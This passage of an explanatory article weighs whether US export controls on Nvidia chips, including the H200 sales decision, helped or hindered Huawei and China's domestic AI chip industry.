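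The opposing argument is that the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies stepped up work on their own accelerators after the first bans in 2022. It also reports that American officials seem to have decided that selling the H200, while holding back newer chips, could slow that work. Jensen Huang had made a similar case, though Nvidia stood to gain from the sales.

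The timing doesn't show whether the American bans caused China's push for its own chips, because China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the bans. Washington's decision to allow H200 sales was a better test. If Chinese companies had been free to buy the H200, demand for Huawei's Ascend chips might have fallen. But Beijing held back about 600,000 H200s, which together have roughly twice the computing power of all the chips Huawei seems to have sold in 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA. The bans may have persuaded Beijing never to depend on American chips again, or Beijing may have wanted its own industry all along. Either way, Washington can no longer slow Huawei just by offering to sell Nvidia's chips.

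The two sides are also partly arguing about different controls. Banning chip sales gives Chinese designers more customers, but restricting memory and lithography machines limits how many chips they can make. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so a further ban on American chips would do little to raise its output in the next year or two. Over a longer period, revenue from the extra customers could pay for the machines and memory that China lacks. If so, the controls could slow Chinese AI in the 2020s but leave the United States with less control over chips in the 2030s.
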